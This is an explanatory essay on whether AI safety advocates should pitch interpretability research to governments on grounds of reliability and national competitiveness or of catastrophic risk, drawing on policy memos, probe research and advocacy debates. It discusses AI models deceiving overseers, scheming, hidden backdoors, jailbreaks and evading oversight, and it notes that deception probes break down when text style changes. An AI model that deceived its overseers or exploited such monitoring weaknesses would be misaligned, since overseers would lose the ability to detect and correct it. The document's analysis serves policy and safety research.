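# Should AI safety advocates argue for interpretability on grounds of reliability and competitiveness?

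## What interpretability is and the different reasons given for funding it

Interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, especially by studying the computations inside it. Companies, universities and non-profit laboratories all do it. Potts, a researcher in the field, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that its project has for years been "entwined" with that of making AI safer. Safety advocates are people and organisations that want interpretability mainly to reduce severe or catastrophic harm from AI. They nonetheless often ask governments to fund it on other grounds, arguing that it would make AI systems more reliable, or that a country which understands its models will outdo its rivals. Whether they should argue this way is partly a question of tactics and partly one of honesty, and depends a good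 deal on what the research can do.

### Why trained models are opaque

When a programmer writes code that lets a delivery app accept tips, a colleague can read that code and see why the app behaves as it does. Developers don't write a language model's behaviour this way. They choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The developers can inspect every one of those numbers and still have no idea what they do together. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

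Trying to understand a model by studying its neurons, the small units of computation, one at a time mostly fails. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), explains that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. This is probably partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers get around this by training a second network that re-expresses the neurons' activity as a far larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features match something a person can name, such as a city or a rhyme.

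*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". To learn whether it had memorised the answer or worked out the state first, the researchers traced which features activated which others. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers call such a chain a circuit.

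The tracing ran on a simplified stand-in for the model, so the team checked the result on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found by using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, it answered "Sacramento". The model did use the two-step route, though it also used a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. In 2025, then, circuit tracing could prove that a particular mechanism existed, but it was far from something an engineer could use to inspect any output.

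Research on circuits is part of *mechanistic* interpretability, which studies how a model solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues list it alongside two older lines of work: building models simple enough to understand, and explaining why a model made one particular decision. People who ask for "interpretability funding" do not always mean the same line of work.

### The reasons for wanting it

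The reason most safety advocates care about most is **catching deception**. A model that deceives people may also mislead them when they question it, so its outward behaviour is weak evidence of whether it is deceptive. Internal evidence might be better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity to train detectors that could distinguish lying denials from honest ones when the transcripts had the same structure.

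**Blocking misuse** means stopping users from getting a model to help them cause harm. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with biological or cyber weapons, but users find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. Amodei points out that developers can discover a jailbreak only by coming across it. He hopes interpretability will let them block jailbreaks systematically and learn what dangerous knowledge a model holds.

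The everyday reason to fund interpretability is **fixing errors**. Language models invent facts, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes detectors that use a model's internal activity to flag invented entities while the model is still writing. A hospital or a bank would want this whether or not it worried about models deceiving people.

Some organisations also have **legal duties to explain** their decisions. Amodei gives mortgage assessments as a case where an opaque model is unusable because the law requires an explanation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) separates interpretability, which concerns how models work in general, from explainability, which concerns why a model produced a specific output and helps the person affected to contest it. A refused borrower needs an explanation of her own case, which a laboratory might be unable to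 give even after great progress on circuits.

**Scientific discovery** is another reason to fund interpretability, because when a model is right about something people don't yet understand, interpretability can help them find out what it has learned. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess and Go program, and taught them to chess grandmasters. It also cites work on Evo 2, a biology model from which scientists have extracted tens of thousands of features that might yield insights into genomics.

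The same four authors also argue that interpretability offers a **national advantage**. They argue that companies that understood genes and chemistry came to dominate medicine, rather than companies that bred new species blindly, and that the same will happen in AI. They warned that researchers who wanted to study the new "reasoning" models were working on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI gave them no access to the internals of its own. One of the four co-founded Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, so he has a stake in the argument as well as expertise. A year later, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued similarly in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the nation that best understands frontier systems will probably be best placed to deploy them at scale.

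These reasons draw on overlapping research, but they differ in who would pay for it. A bank that wants fewer errors can buy a tool that reduces them, but no customer pays a developer to establish that a model would not deceive its overseers in a situation that has not yet arisen. The usual argument for public research funding is that governments should fund what markets will not. By that argument, the reasons with the least commercial appeal are the strongest reasons for public funding.

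### One tool with two uses

The overlap is easiest to see in a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. To build one, a researcher collects example texts and labels each according to whether it has the property. She runs the texts through the model, records the activations at some layer and trains the classifier to predict the labels from them. In the simplest version the classifier is a single list of weights, *w*. If a text has *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its score is

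(*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

and the probe flags the text when the score passes a chosen threshold.

Probes give only a limited understanding of a model. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not whether the model uses that information. A probe also cannot find anything its builder did not think to label.

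Probes are cheap, though, and work well enough that companies have put them into products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every request, which can double the running cost. A probe costs much less because it reuses activations the first model has already computed. The best probes performed about as well as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the error rate fell when the team passed the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

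Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the same tool in a commercial setting. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses and other personal data from the messages that customers send to its AI agents. Goodfire ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one and trained probes on its activations, using synthetic messages because real ones would have exposed customers' data. By Goodfire's own figures, the probe scored 96% on a combined measure of missed items and false alarms, while the same small model scored 51% when prompted to do the task. Goodfire also reports that Rakuten deployed the probes even though a conventional classifier, built on a smaller model and trained for the task, matched the probe on one measure and beat it on another.

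Google and Rakuten train their probes in nearly the same way, and the main difference is in the labels. A government grant that produced better probes would help Google stop hackers and Rakuten protect its customers' privacy, and an advocate could truthfully tell a minister so.

The overlap has limits, however. It is harder to catch an attacker who is trying to avoid detection than to spot an address that a Rakuten customer types openly, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. Detecting deception is harder still. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that simple deception probes raise false alarms on honest answers, and they advise developers to match probes to particular kinds of deception instead of seeking a universal detector. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) got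 near-perfect detection on clean data, but performance collapsed when the style of the text changed, unless the training data had included such changes. A probe that meets a paying customer's needs may therefore be far from good enough to detect deception, the use safety advocates care about most.

### Reliability, adoption, competitiveness and catastrophic risk

Policy papers tend to conflate four ideas. *Reliability* is the degree to which a system does what its users expect under the conditions in which they use it, with an error rate they can estimate. *Adoption* is how widely organisations use AI and the importance of the tasks they use it for. *Competitiveness* is a company's or country's standing relative to its rivals. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Most of that harm would fall on people who neither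 built nor bought the system.

The reliability argument is that interpretability makes AI systems more dependable, so more organisations use them. The competitiveness argument adds that the country where this happens gains an advantage over its rivals. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* supports the reliability argument with a warning from the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body that reported in 2021. The commission wrote that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. Any of these steps can fail. A dependable system may still cost too much to adopt, and if researchers publish their methods, rival countries can use them too.

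A model can also be reliable without being safe from catastrophe. If it faithfully does whatever its user asks, its reliability makes it more dangerous when the user wants to make a pathogen. A model that sabotages one task in a million might still meet any commercial standard of dependability, even though that task could be a critical one.

### Emphasis, omission and false assertion

Suppose an advocate fears deceptive AI above all and has ten minutes with a senator who worries about China. She can use emphasis, talking mostly about competitiveness because it is a true reason that suits the listener, and mentioning deception briefly. She can use omission, leaving out deception altogether even though it is the reason that moves her most. Or she can make a false assertion, promising that interpretability will make military AI dependable within two years when she doubts that it will. "Framing",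 in the sense of choosing which true considerations to put first, covers emphasis but not false assertion.

The Federation of American Scientists memo is a fair example of emphasis. Most of it argues for American leadership and sets out three policy recommendations. Its list of weaknesses in current AI systems gives a paragraph each to outdated facts, leaked secrets and jailbreaks, but only part of a sentence to the possibility that systems could be misaligned and scheme (pursue goals of their own while hiding them). The memo openly describes interpretability as a subfield of AI safety and discloses that its author held an AI safety policy fellowship. But the fellowship does not show which reason mattered most to the author. It is generally hard to tell whether an argument omits the speaker's real reason, because the audience cannot see the speaker's motive.

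Some people who make the practical case are not hiding a fear of catastrophe. Potts is optimistic that interpretability will help safety in the long run, but thinks that gains so far have come mostly from testing models' behaviour and from good engineering. He advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety" and to achieve more concrete improvements to models, so he would be candid in arguing that interpretability leads to better models. An advocate who privately regards better products as a side benefit leaves out her main reason when she makes the same argument, and she says something false if the senator asks whether better products are her main reason and she answers yes.

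### Why the question arose in Washington in 2025

Political changes in early 2025 made the choice pressing. On 20 January President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, and three days later he ordered an action plan to strengthen American leadership in the technology. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on 6 February, invited proposals of up to 15 pages by 15 March for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies unnecessary burdens. Its suggested topics included risks as well as "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs". Advocates could therefore still argue for interpretability on grounds of risk, but they could easily guess that reliability and competitiveness would be more persuasive.

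Many respondents used the administration's language. Bau and colleagues put "AI Dominance" in their title. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed research "moonshots" to solve "AI reliability and security". Even the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS AF) presented its recommendations as policies that "protect U.S. leadership and global stability". The White House published the resulting AI Action Plan in July 2025.

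Advocates who face an audience like this can lead with reliability and competitiveness, lead with catastrophic risk, or state both reasons openly. They disagree about whether the reliability argument is true and whether it wins support that the risk argument would not. They also disagree about whether money raised this way pulls research towards product debugging, the repair of faults that customers already notice, and whether people will trust advocates less once they learn what motivated them. Finally, they disagree about whether years of selling interpretability as good for business weaken the case for later requiring developers by law to protect everyone else.

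## The case for leading with reliability and competitiveness

An advocate who leads with reliability and competitiveness need not think that catastrophic risk is small. She may think it is the most important problem there is, and decide for that reason to use whichever true argument gets the research funded soonest. Her case has six premises:

1. Research into the insides of AI models lowers the chance of a catastrophe.
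2. Companies will pay for too little of this research, so governments should pay for more of it.
3. The research also makes AI more dependable, which leads more organisations to use it and strengthens the country that funds it.
4. The officials who control research money care more about adoption and national strength than about catastrophe, so they will give more to an advocate who leads with those.
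5. Enough of the extra money goes to work that bears on catastrophic risk to make up for the money that goes elsewhere.
6. The argument does no damage, for instance to advocates' reputations or to later regulation, that outweighs the gain.

Most safety advocates already accept that the research lowers risk and that companies underfund it, so the dispute is about the other four premises. The argument depends on all of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%.

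### Unreliable AI "stalls out"

The Federation of American Scientists memo, published in June 2025, gives a detailed version of the adoption argument. It starts from the National Security Commission's warning that AI will "stall out" if people find it unreliable, and adds a deadline. AI companies expect to need five to ten years to reliably understand the insides of their models, while some forecasters thought AI might match people's general abilities as early as 2027. A government that reached that point without better interpretability would have to either deploy very powerful systems that nobody understood or hold back and fall behind.

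A safety advocate and a general can both accept this argument. The advocate fears that the government will deploy systems it does not understand, and the general fears that a rival will get ahead. Faster interpretability research would help with both problems.

The memo's author then explains how interpretability might help with three faults in current systems. The first is that models keep relying on outdated facts. Researchers can already edit individual facts in a model, but the edits tend to damage its performance elsewhere. The second is that models memorise secrets that attackers can extract, and attempts to make them forget have similar side effects. If engineers knew how a model stores what it knows, they might be able to make both kinds of change without this damage. The third is jailbreaks, which the author, like Amodei, hopes interpretability will help to block. The author presents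 these benefits as possible rather than established, acknowledges that interpretability has its sceptics, and says that a safety strategy also needs good evaluations and ways to control models.

The memo has three recommendations:

- **Research money.** The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy across the federal government, would name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national plan for AI research. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to align their budgets with the plan, and the agencies would ask Congress for the money. They could spend it on grants and prizes, or on promises to buy tools that don't exist yet.
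- **Research agreements.** Federal agencies would work with AI companies and interpretability laboratories to attack systems intended for high-stakes use. The laboratories would then try to repair the weaknesses that the attacks exposed.
- **Procurement.** When agencies compared bids for high-stakes systems, they would count poor understanding of a system's inner workings as part of its cost. A more interpretable system could then beat a cheaper one.

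The procurement idea is the most interesting of these because it would give developers a commercial reason to do the research themselves. But it works only if someone can rank systems by how interpretable they are, which is hard at present by the memo's own account.

Other policy groups were making similar requests. IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, which the Federation of American Scientists published on the same day, asked for the same national plan to include research on assurance and security. The federation also warned, in its own recommendations for American AI policy, that adoption "will stall" without public trust.

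### National advantage and the lesson of AOL

In their March 2025 submission, Bau and colleagues go further than the memo, which treats opacity as an obstacle to using AI. They expect understanding AI to determine which companies dominate the industry.

Bau and colleagues' main historical example is AOL, which controlled internet access for millions of people around 2000 and was worth $350 billion by their figure. They argue that AOL fell because it assumed that whoever controlled access to the internet would dominate it, while companies such as Google and Amazon won by making the open web useful and understandable. They think American AI companies are repeating AOL's mistake by selling access to their models while keeping the internals closed.

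The submission's comparison with biochemistry is better than its comparison with Google and AOL. A chemist who understands how a protein works can design a drug that acts on it, and an engineer who understands a circuit in a model might be able to repair it. Google beat AOL by organising what other people had written, not by explaining how a machine worked, and the submission uses the word very loosely when it calls this "Internet interpretability". The AOL story is better evidence for open access than for research into how models work internally.

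Open access is much of what the four authors want. They ask the government to fund the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service that Bau directs. A company keeps its model on secure machines, and outside researchers send code there to run alongside it. The researchers can observe and alter the model's calculations but cannot copy the model. The four authors also ask for a working group on interpretability and control at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and for the government to reserve computing power for interpretability research.

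Bau and colleagues based the urgency of their submission on competition from China. They wrote that Meta was the only large American provider releasing its big models openly, while Chinese developers seemed to be settling on open models as the norm. Researchers were already turning to DeepSeek R1, and Bau and colleagues feared that China's more open community would out-innovate America's. Even an official who has never worried about deceptive AI can understand that concern. Wider access to models would also help safety advocates, because researchers need the same access to look for signs of deception as they do to improve a product.

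### Why taxpayers should pay

IFP argues that the government should fund this work even though companies already spend so much on AI, because companies have concentrated on commercial applications. As a result, it says, AI has become far more capable without matching progress in interpretability, robustness or security. IFP points to earlier cases in which governments used public money to steer a technology, including solar power, the early internet and the Human Genome Project.

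It proposes a "grand challenge" for interpretability, comparable in ambition to the genome project, to map how models process information when they use particular abilities. Defence and intelligence agencies would write profiles of the kinds of interpretability they need. Researchers would compete for prizes for work such as finding circuits or breaking networks down into understandable parts. The government would also commit in advance to buy solutions that met its criteria.

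IFP connects this to competitiveness in two ways. If American models are more reliable than foreign ones, the rest of the world is more likely to choose them, including for scientific work that earns little money but builds influence. The armed forces would also benefit, because unreliability is slowing their adoption of AI.

If interpretability improves products, however, companies have a reason to pay for it themselves. The best reply is that basic discoveries spread. A company that worked out how models store facts would bear the whole cost of the research while its rivals shared the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for another to do it. But this reply weakens the competitiveness argument, because some of those rivals are foreign. IFP recognises the problem in discussing open models, noting that users can switch between them easily and that public goods such as open datasets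 also help developers in other countries. It hopes that greater reliability would make American models "sticky" enough to overcome this.

### How much of the risk argument remains

In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists describes policy thinkers developing ideas for how government can "better understand and manage AI risks". The interpretability memo came out of the same fellowship programme, yet it mentions scheming only in passing, and none of its three worked examples deals with it. The memo gives more attention to misuse, with a passage on jailbreaks that is explicitly about hazardous knowledge.

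The main danger IFP describes in its interpretability proposal is the hidden backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. IFP says that nobody can reliably detect one. Elsewhere in its submission, IFP asks for better protection against model theft and for a government team that can assess models' military implications. In the interpretability proposal, IFP does not mention that a model might develop deceptive aims without anyone planting them.

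Bau and colleagues try to calm the larger worry about superhuman AI. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who has said that people facing it will be like three-year-olds. They reply that people can always inspect an AI system's calculations, which is impossible with a cleverer human opponent. They write that with the right tools, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach".

This was a large promise to make in 2025, when the developers of circuit tracing found that it gave them satisfying insight on only a minority of prompts. An official who believed the promise might reasonably conclude that solving the problem of superhuman AI requires little more than money.

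The dangers that these documents still mention mostly involve a human enemy, such as a spy who steals a model or an attacker who extracts its secrets. A defender of the approach could argue that this matters less than it seems, because backdoors and hidden aims pose a similar technical problem. In both cases, researchers must find behaviour that ordinary testing does not trigger. A defence agency that paid for a good backdoor detector might therefore give safety researchers much of what they need to detect scheming, whatever its reason for paying.

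### The "negative alignment tax"

AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, goes further and argues that safety work itself makes AI more capable. Its argument is about *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, which includes interpretability. People in the field use the term *alignment tax* for what developers lose by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a common view that the best possible case is no tax, in which aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance. The essay proposes a negative tax, in which a technique makes a system more capable by making it safer. Companies would adopt such a technique out of self-interest, and competition would push them towards safety.

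The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models less harmful, but companies adopted it mainly because it made models much more useful.

*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* pitches this idea to Washington. Solar power once looked like an expensive sacrifice for the environment, but sustained investment cut its price from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30. The essay predicts a similar path for alignment and lists ten studies in which techniques often described as safety measures also improved performance. In one, a small model learned to criticise other models' answers so well that people preferred its critiques to those of much larger models. In another, a model got better at mathematics after training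 with feedback on each step of its reasoning.

The list offers little evidence about interpretability, though. Only one of the ten studies works with a model's features, and it uses them to steer the model's output more precisely. The rest concern feedback, critique and other ways of training or prompting. They may show that some safety techniques bring enough practical benefit to justify the effort, but an official would learn little from them about whether studying circuits does.

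The essays drew strong objections. One is mathematical. Let *C*(*k*) be the lowest cost of building any system with capability *k*, and *A*(*k*) the lowest cost of building an aligned system with the same capability. The alignment tax is then

*A*(*k*) − *C*(*k*)

Every aligned system is also a system, so *A*(*k*) can never be smaller than *C*(*k*), and the alignment tax can never fall below zero. AE Studio answers that this is largely a dispute about definitions. Its claim is about individual techniques, and a technique invented for safety might add so much capability that even a greedy company would have to use it.

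Both sides can be right, since RLHF may earn back many times its cost while the cheapest fully aligned system still costs far more than the cheapest dangerous one. But a government mostly needs to know the cost of the whole system, which evidence about single techniques does not establish.

A critic raised a second objection in the thread under *Making a conservative case for alignment*, AE Studio's essay on persuading Republicans. The critic distinguished a model's ability to behave well from its tendency to do so. RLHF makes a chatbot better at following instructions, which customers value. The critic argued that nobody doubts a vastly more intelligent system would be *able* to follow instructions, and that the danger is that it would choose not to. If the critic is right, the commercial success of RLHF is little evidence of how the systems that safety advocates fear most would behave.

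AE Studio accepts part of this. A footnote in the clean-energy essay says that its methods are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may evade human oversight more easily. Rosenblatt (2025) published a version of the same essay for conservatives, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, on 25 February 2025. It replaces solar power with the F-16, a light fighter that military leaders at first dismissed and air forces around the world later bought. It also uses "us conservatives" where the other version refers to right-leaning policymakers.

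Replacing solar panels with a fighter jet is an ordinary change of emphasis. But Rosenblatt's version also drops the clean-energy version's footnote about superintelligence, so its readers learn that AI poses "real risks" without learning that the recommended methods will probably not handle the worst of them. The footnote may have been cut for length, but conservative readers still get a more reassuring picture than AE Studio gave to an audience that already worried about AI.

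Other readers of the clean-energy essay asked about time and money. One pointed out that the plan assumes superintelligent systems will not arrive before the research produces useful results. AE Studio replied that it hopes there is enough time but does not know, and that it thinks the attempt is worth making.

Another asked whether officials could tell real alignment work from ordinary product development that a company had relabelled to get a subsidy. This is a serious problem for AE Studio's proposals, which would have the government offer grants, computing credits or preferential contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods, and reserve computing power on federal land for "capability-friendly" alignment research. If capability gains count in an application's favour, relabelled product development would look like a strong candidate for support.

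AE Studio has kept making the argument. Its *Media & writing* describes a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, with the line that winning the race and making AI safe are "the same problem".

### What AE Studio told Republicans

The premise that officials will give more for reliability and national strength needs evidence from people who have tried making that argument. AE Studio offers some in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, written after the 2024 election. In its earlier survey, more than 98% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists who answered did not call themselves conservative. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many work on AI risk.) AE Studio concluded that few people in the field knew how to talk to the party about to govern.

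AE Studio's staff spent months meeting representatives from the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and researchers at influential think tanks. They began with technical basics, such as how little anyone knows about how models work internally and how reliably models improve as they get bigger. They then gave examples of weak security at leading laboratories and of Chinese theft of intellectual property. By AE Studio's account, the policymakers grasped the seriousness of the problem and then began to suggest remedies themselves, including more money for the government's AI Safety Institute. They were also receptive to a joint public and private safety programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

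This is useful testimony, but AE Studio was judging its own work and had no comparison group. It also disclosed a financial interest, since it does the kind of unconventional alignment research it urged lawmakers to fund. It had at first hesitated to ask for the funding because of that interest.

The account also only partly supports leading with competitiveness. AE Studio's staff emphasised American leadership, but they also told lawmakers plainly about the risk from highly capable AI, and they thought people took the subject seriously because of that explanation. They credit much of their success to sharing their audience's values, and advise others against "feigning allegiance". An advocate who dislikes the Republican Party could use the same arguments but would lack much of what made them persuasive.

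One self-described moderate who votes for conservatives and doubts the more alarming claims about AI thought the approach would be somewhat persuasive. He said advocates would have to overcome conservatives' doubt that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, and their suspicion that "alignment" means making models agree with left-leaning technology companies. AE Studio agreed. His comment helps explain the appeal of words like "reliability", which don't raise that suspicion.

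Another commenter thought that any appeal to a party's ideology would polarise the subject. If an argument depends on conservative values, he reasoned, it will put off progressives, and if it doesn't, advocates could make it without mentioning conservatives. AE Studio replied that polarisation had already begun. It said some progressives had attached other causes to AI safety, and conservatives were coming to see it as an attempt to stifle innovation. The exchange is more relevant to "conservative" pitches than to reliability, since both parties want military systems that work.

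The critic who raised the difference between ability and tendency also objected to AE Studio's assurance that safety "doesn't require slowing progress". He thought slowing down would probably be necessary and that politicians should hear such "hard truths". He offered odds of at least ten to one that Republicans would sooner accept a substantial cost for safety than researchers would find a way to align the most dangerous systems at a profit. If he is right about Republicans, the premise that officials will pay only for competitiveness is too pessimistic.

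Events since then partly support the pessimists. According to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, President Trump called AI risk a "HOAX" in September 2026, and his allies settled on beating China as their main rationale.

### When the trade pays

The argument accepts that some of the money will go to work with no bearing on catastrophe, and claims that the larger total makes up for it. A simple inequality shows when that is true. Let *B*₀ be the money that advocates win by leading with catastrophic risk, and *s*₀ the share of it that pays for work bearing on that risk. Let *B*₁ and *s*₁ be the same quantities when they lead with reliability and competitiveness. The reliability pitch puts more money into work on catastrophic risk if

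*B*₁ × *s*₁ > *B*₀ × *s*₀

A grant counts towards *s* if its results would help to prevent a catastrophe, whatever the funder's motive. A grant to develop a probe that a hospital uses to catch invented facts would count if the same research improved the detection of lies. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

| Pitch | Money won | Share bearing on catastrophic risk | Money bearing on catastrophic risk |
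|---|---|---|---|
| Lead with risk | $10m | 0.9 | $9m |
| Lead with reliability | $40m | 0.3 | $12m |
| Lead with reliability, break-even share | $40m | 0.225 | $9m |
| Lead with reliability, lower share | $40m | 0.2 | $8m |

With these numbers the reliability pitch wins by $3m, even though 70% of its money goes elsewhere. It loses if *s*₁ falls below 0.225, which is $9m divided by $40m. A pitch that raises four times as much money breaks even with a share one quarter as large. The margin is thin, since it would disappear if programme managers moved $3m of the $40m from studying deception to fixing customers' complaints.

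The pitch looks best when *B*₀ is close to zero. If the officials in charge regard catastrophic risk as a hoax and will pay nothing to reduce it, any positive *s*₁ is better than the alternative. The memo's deadline strengthens the point, because an advocate who thinks dangerous systems may arrive within a few years cannot simply wait for a government that shares her concerns.

One complication counts against the reliability pitch. Some of the research might have happened anyway, which is more likely when it has commercial value. Suppose that nobody else would have paid for 60% of the relevant work under the reliability pitch, against 90% under the risk pitch. The reliability pitch then adds $7.2m of its $12m, and the risk pitch adds $8.1m of its $9m, so leading with risk does better.

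The inequality also leaves out any harm done by the remaining money. A commenter on AE Studio's essay worried that members of Congress who sincerely cared about safety might fund a Manhattan Project for AI, and that a hawkish director might then use it to build more powerful systems. Suppose that each dollar spent on other work speeds up dangerous AI enough that it would take *h* dollars of safety research to undo the harm. In the invented example, $28m goes to other work under the reliability pitch and $1m under the risk pitch. The net benefits, in millions of dollars, are 12 − 28*h* and 9 − *h*. They are equal when *h* is one ninth, so the reliability pitch loses its advantage if the harm from each dollar of other work takes about 11 cents of safety research to undo. This is a particular problem for AE Studio's argument, because the extra capability that would make safety research attractive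 to companies could also cause the harm.

Advocates have some influence over *s*₁ after the money arrives, because they can try to shape the terms of the grants. Under IFP's plan, defence and intelligence agencies would specify the kinds of interpretability they wanted before researchers competed for prizes. If the agencies requested detectors of hidden backdoors, more of the money would go to work on catastrophic risk than if they requested fewer factual errors. Either request would fit a programme that Congress had funded to make American AI more reliable.

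## The case for leading with catastrophic risk

An agency that funds reliable AI will request tools for detecting hidden behaviour only if someone there understands why this matters more than reducing factual errors. Advocates who lead with catastrophic risk would say at the first meeting that nobody understands how the most powerful AI systems work, that such a system might one day deceive its overseers, and that the government should pay for research that could detect the deception in time.

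The best-known arguments for speaking this plainly come from people who want to halt the development of more powerful AI. These arguments concern AI policy in general rather than research grants. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* explained why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had rejected advice to sound more moderate. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, urged others in AI policy to speak as openly. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture went further in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), accusing much of the AI safety community of dishonesty.

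An advocate can accept much of this without wanting a halt. One of Soares's readers, who disagrees with him on many topics, agreed that people who voice their concerns should do so without shame. But the reader thought they could simply say that AI poses a real threat to humanity's survival and that society should do more about it.

### A danger that nobody mentions

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing a guest said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official was more worried that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

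This official already knew about the danger, but one who didn't would have left thinking about Iran. Policymakers cannot respond to a danger nobody tells them about, and Soares adds that talking about lesser dangers uses up the available time and confuses people trying to understand the situation.

The argument applies to interpretability because the reason for the research affects its design. Researchers can test their tools on ordinary conversations if they want to make a customer-service model more reliable, but to learn whether the tools would detect a deceptive model, they also need to test them on models that are trying to avoid detection. An official who has heard only about reliability has little reason to fund that extra work.

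Officials sometimes ask about catastrophic risk and get little in reply. According to a commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay, Senator Peters asked Jason Matheny, an influential figure in AI policy, at a Senate hearing what risk artificial general intelligence (AGI) posed. AGI is roughly AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Matheny said he didn't know, and recommended outside audits and closer tracking of computing power. The commenter thought Matheny was privately more worried than his answer suggested. That is hard to know from outside, and "I don't know" may be an honest answer to a request for a forecast.

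The best reply to the argument is that some advocates already state the danger, so others can specialise. Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, submitted his *Written statement* (2023) to a Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". MIRI presents its bluntness as filling a gap, since many other organisations were already building coalitions and making compromises. An advocate with ten minutes to discuss interpretability might reasonably leave it to MIRI to raise the risk of extinction.

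This works only if officials hear from both kinds of advocate, but the people who write research grant terms may never have met anyone from MIRI. In the autumn of 2026, almost three years after the Senate forum, MIRI wrote that the danger had become known in the policy world "only recently".

Interpretability advocates can also make the risk argument more easily than most, because much of the case for fearing AI begins with the fact that nobody understands it. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes the models as "akin to black boxes", and MIRI warns on its website that people don't understand present systems well enough to control them completely. An advocate who tells a minister that developers cannot explain their own models has already made half of the risk argument, and needs only to add that a system nobody understands might develop goals of its own.

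### How silence feeds on itself

Leahy and Alfour describe a line of reasoning they kept hearing from colleagues, investors and politicians. Someone thinks it would be best if progress towards AGI stopped, but judges this infeasible, so he advocates something more modest. He keeps quiet about his real view because he fears that stating it would make him less credible when he argues for the modest proposal.

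When many people withhold a view because it seems extreme, their silence makes it seem more extreme and discourages others from stating it. Leahy and Alfour say that when they called for a stop, people often told them they were a "minority voice" in AI safety. These people had seen safety researchers publicly endorse responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. They had not seen the same researchers say that nobody would be building such models in a saner world.

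Suppose, for example, that 100 advisers privately want AI development to stop, and that each will say so once enough others have. The first will speak without waiting for anyone, the second needs one other person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on. All 100 end up speaking. Now suppose that the third adviser is slightly more cautious and waits for three people instead of two. Only the first two speak, because everyone else is waiting for at least three people. An official who counts the speakers will wrongly conclude that only 2% of advisers want a stop.

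People who work in policy may also make each other more cautious. One commenter on the essay spoke to a number of them while helping to evaluate a grant, and almost all worried to some degree about newcomers "poisoning the well". For example, a young enthusiast might propose a good policy so clumsily that congressional staff decide he is a fool. When a more experienced group brings the same policy six months later, staff already associate it with him. The commenter thought this danger was real, but he also suspected that advocates were preventing the Overton window, the range of respectable opinion, from moving by all trying to stay within it.

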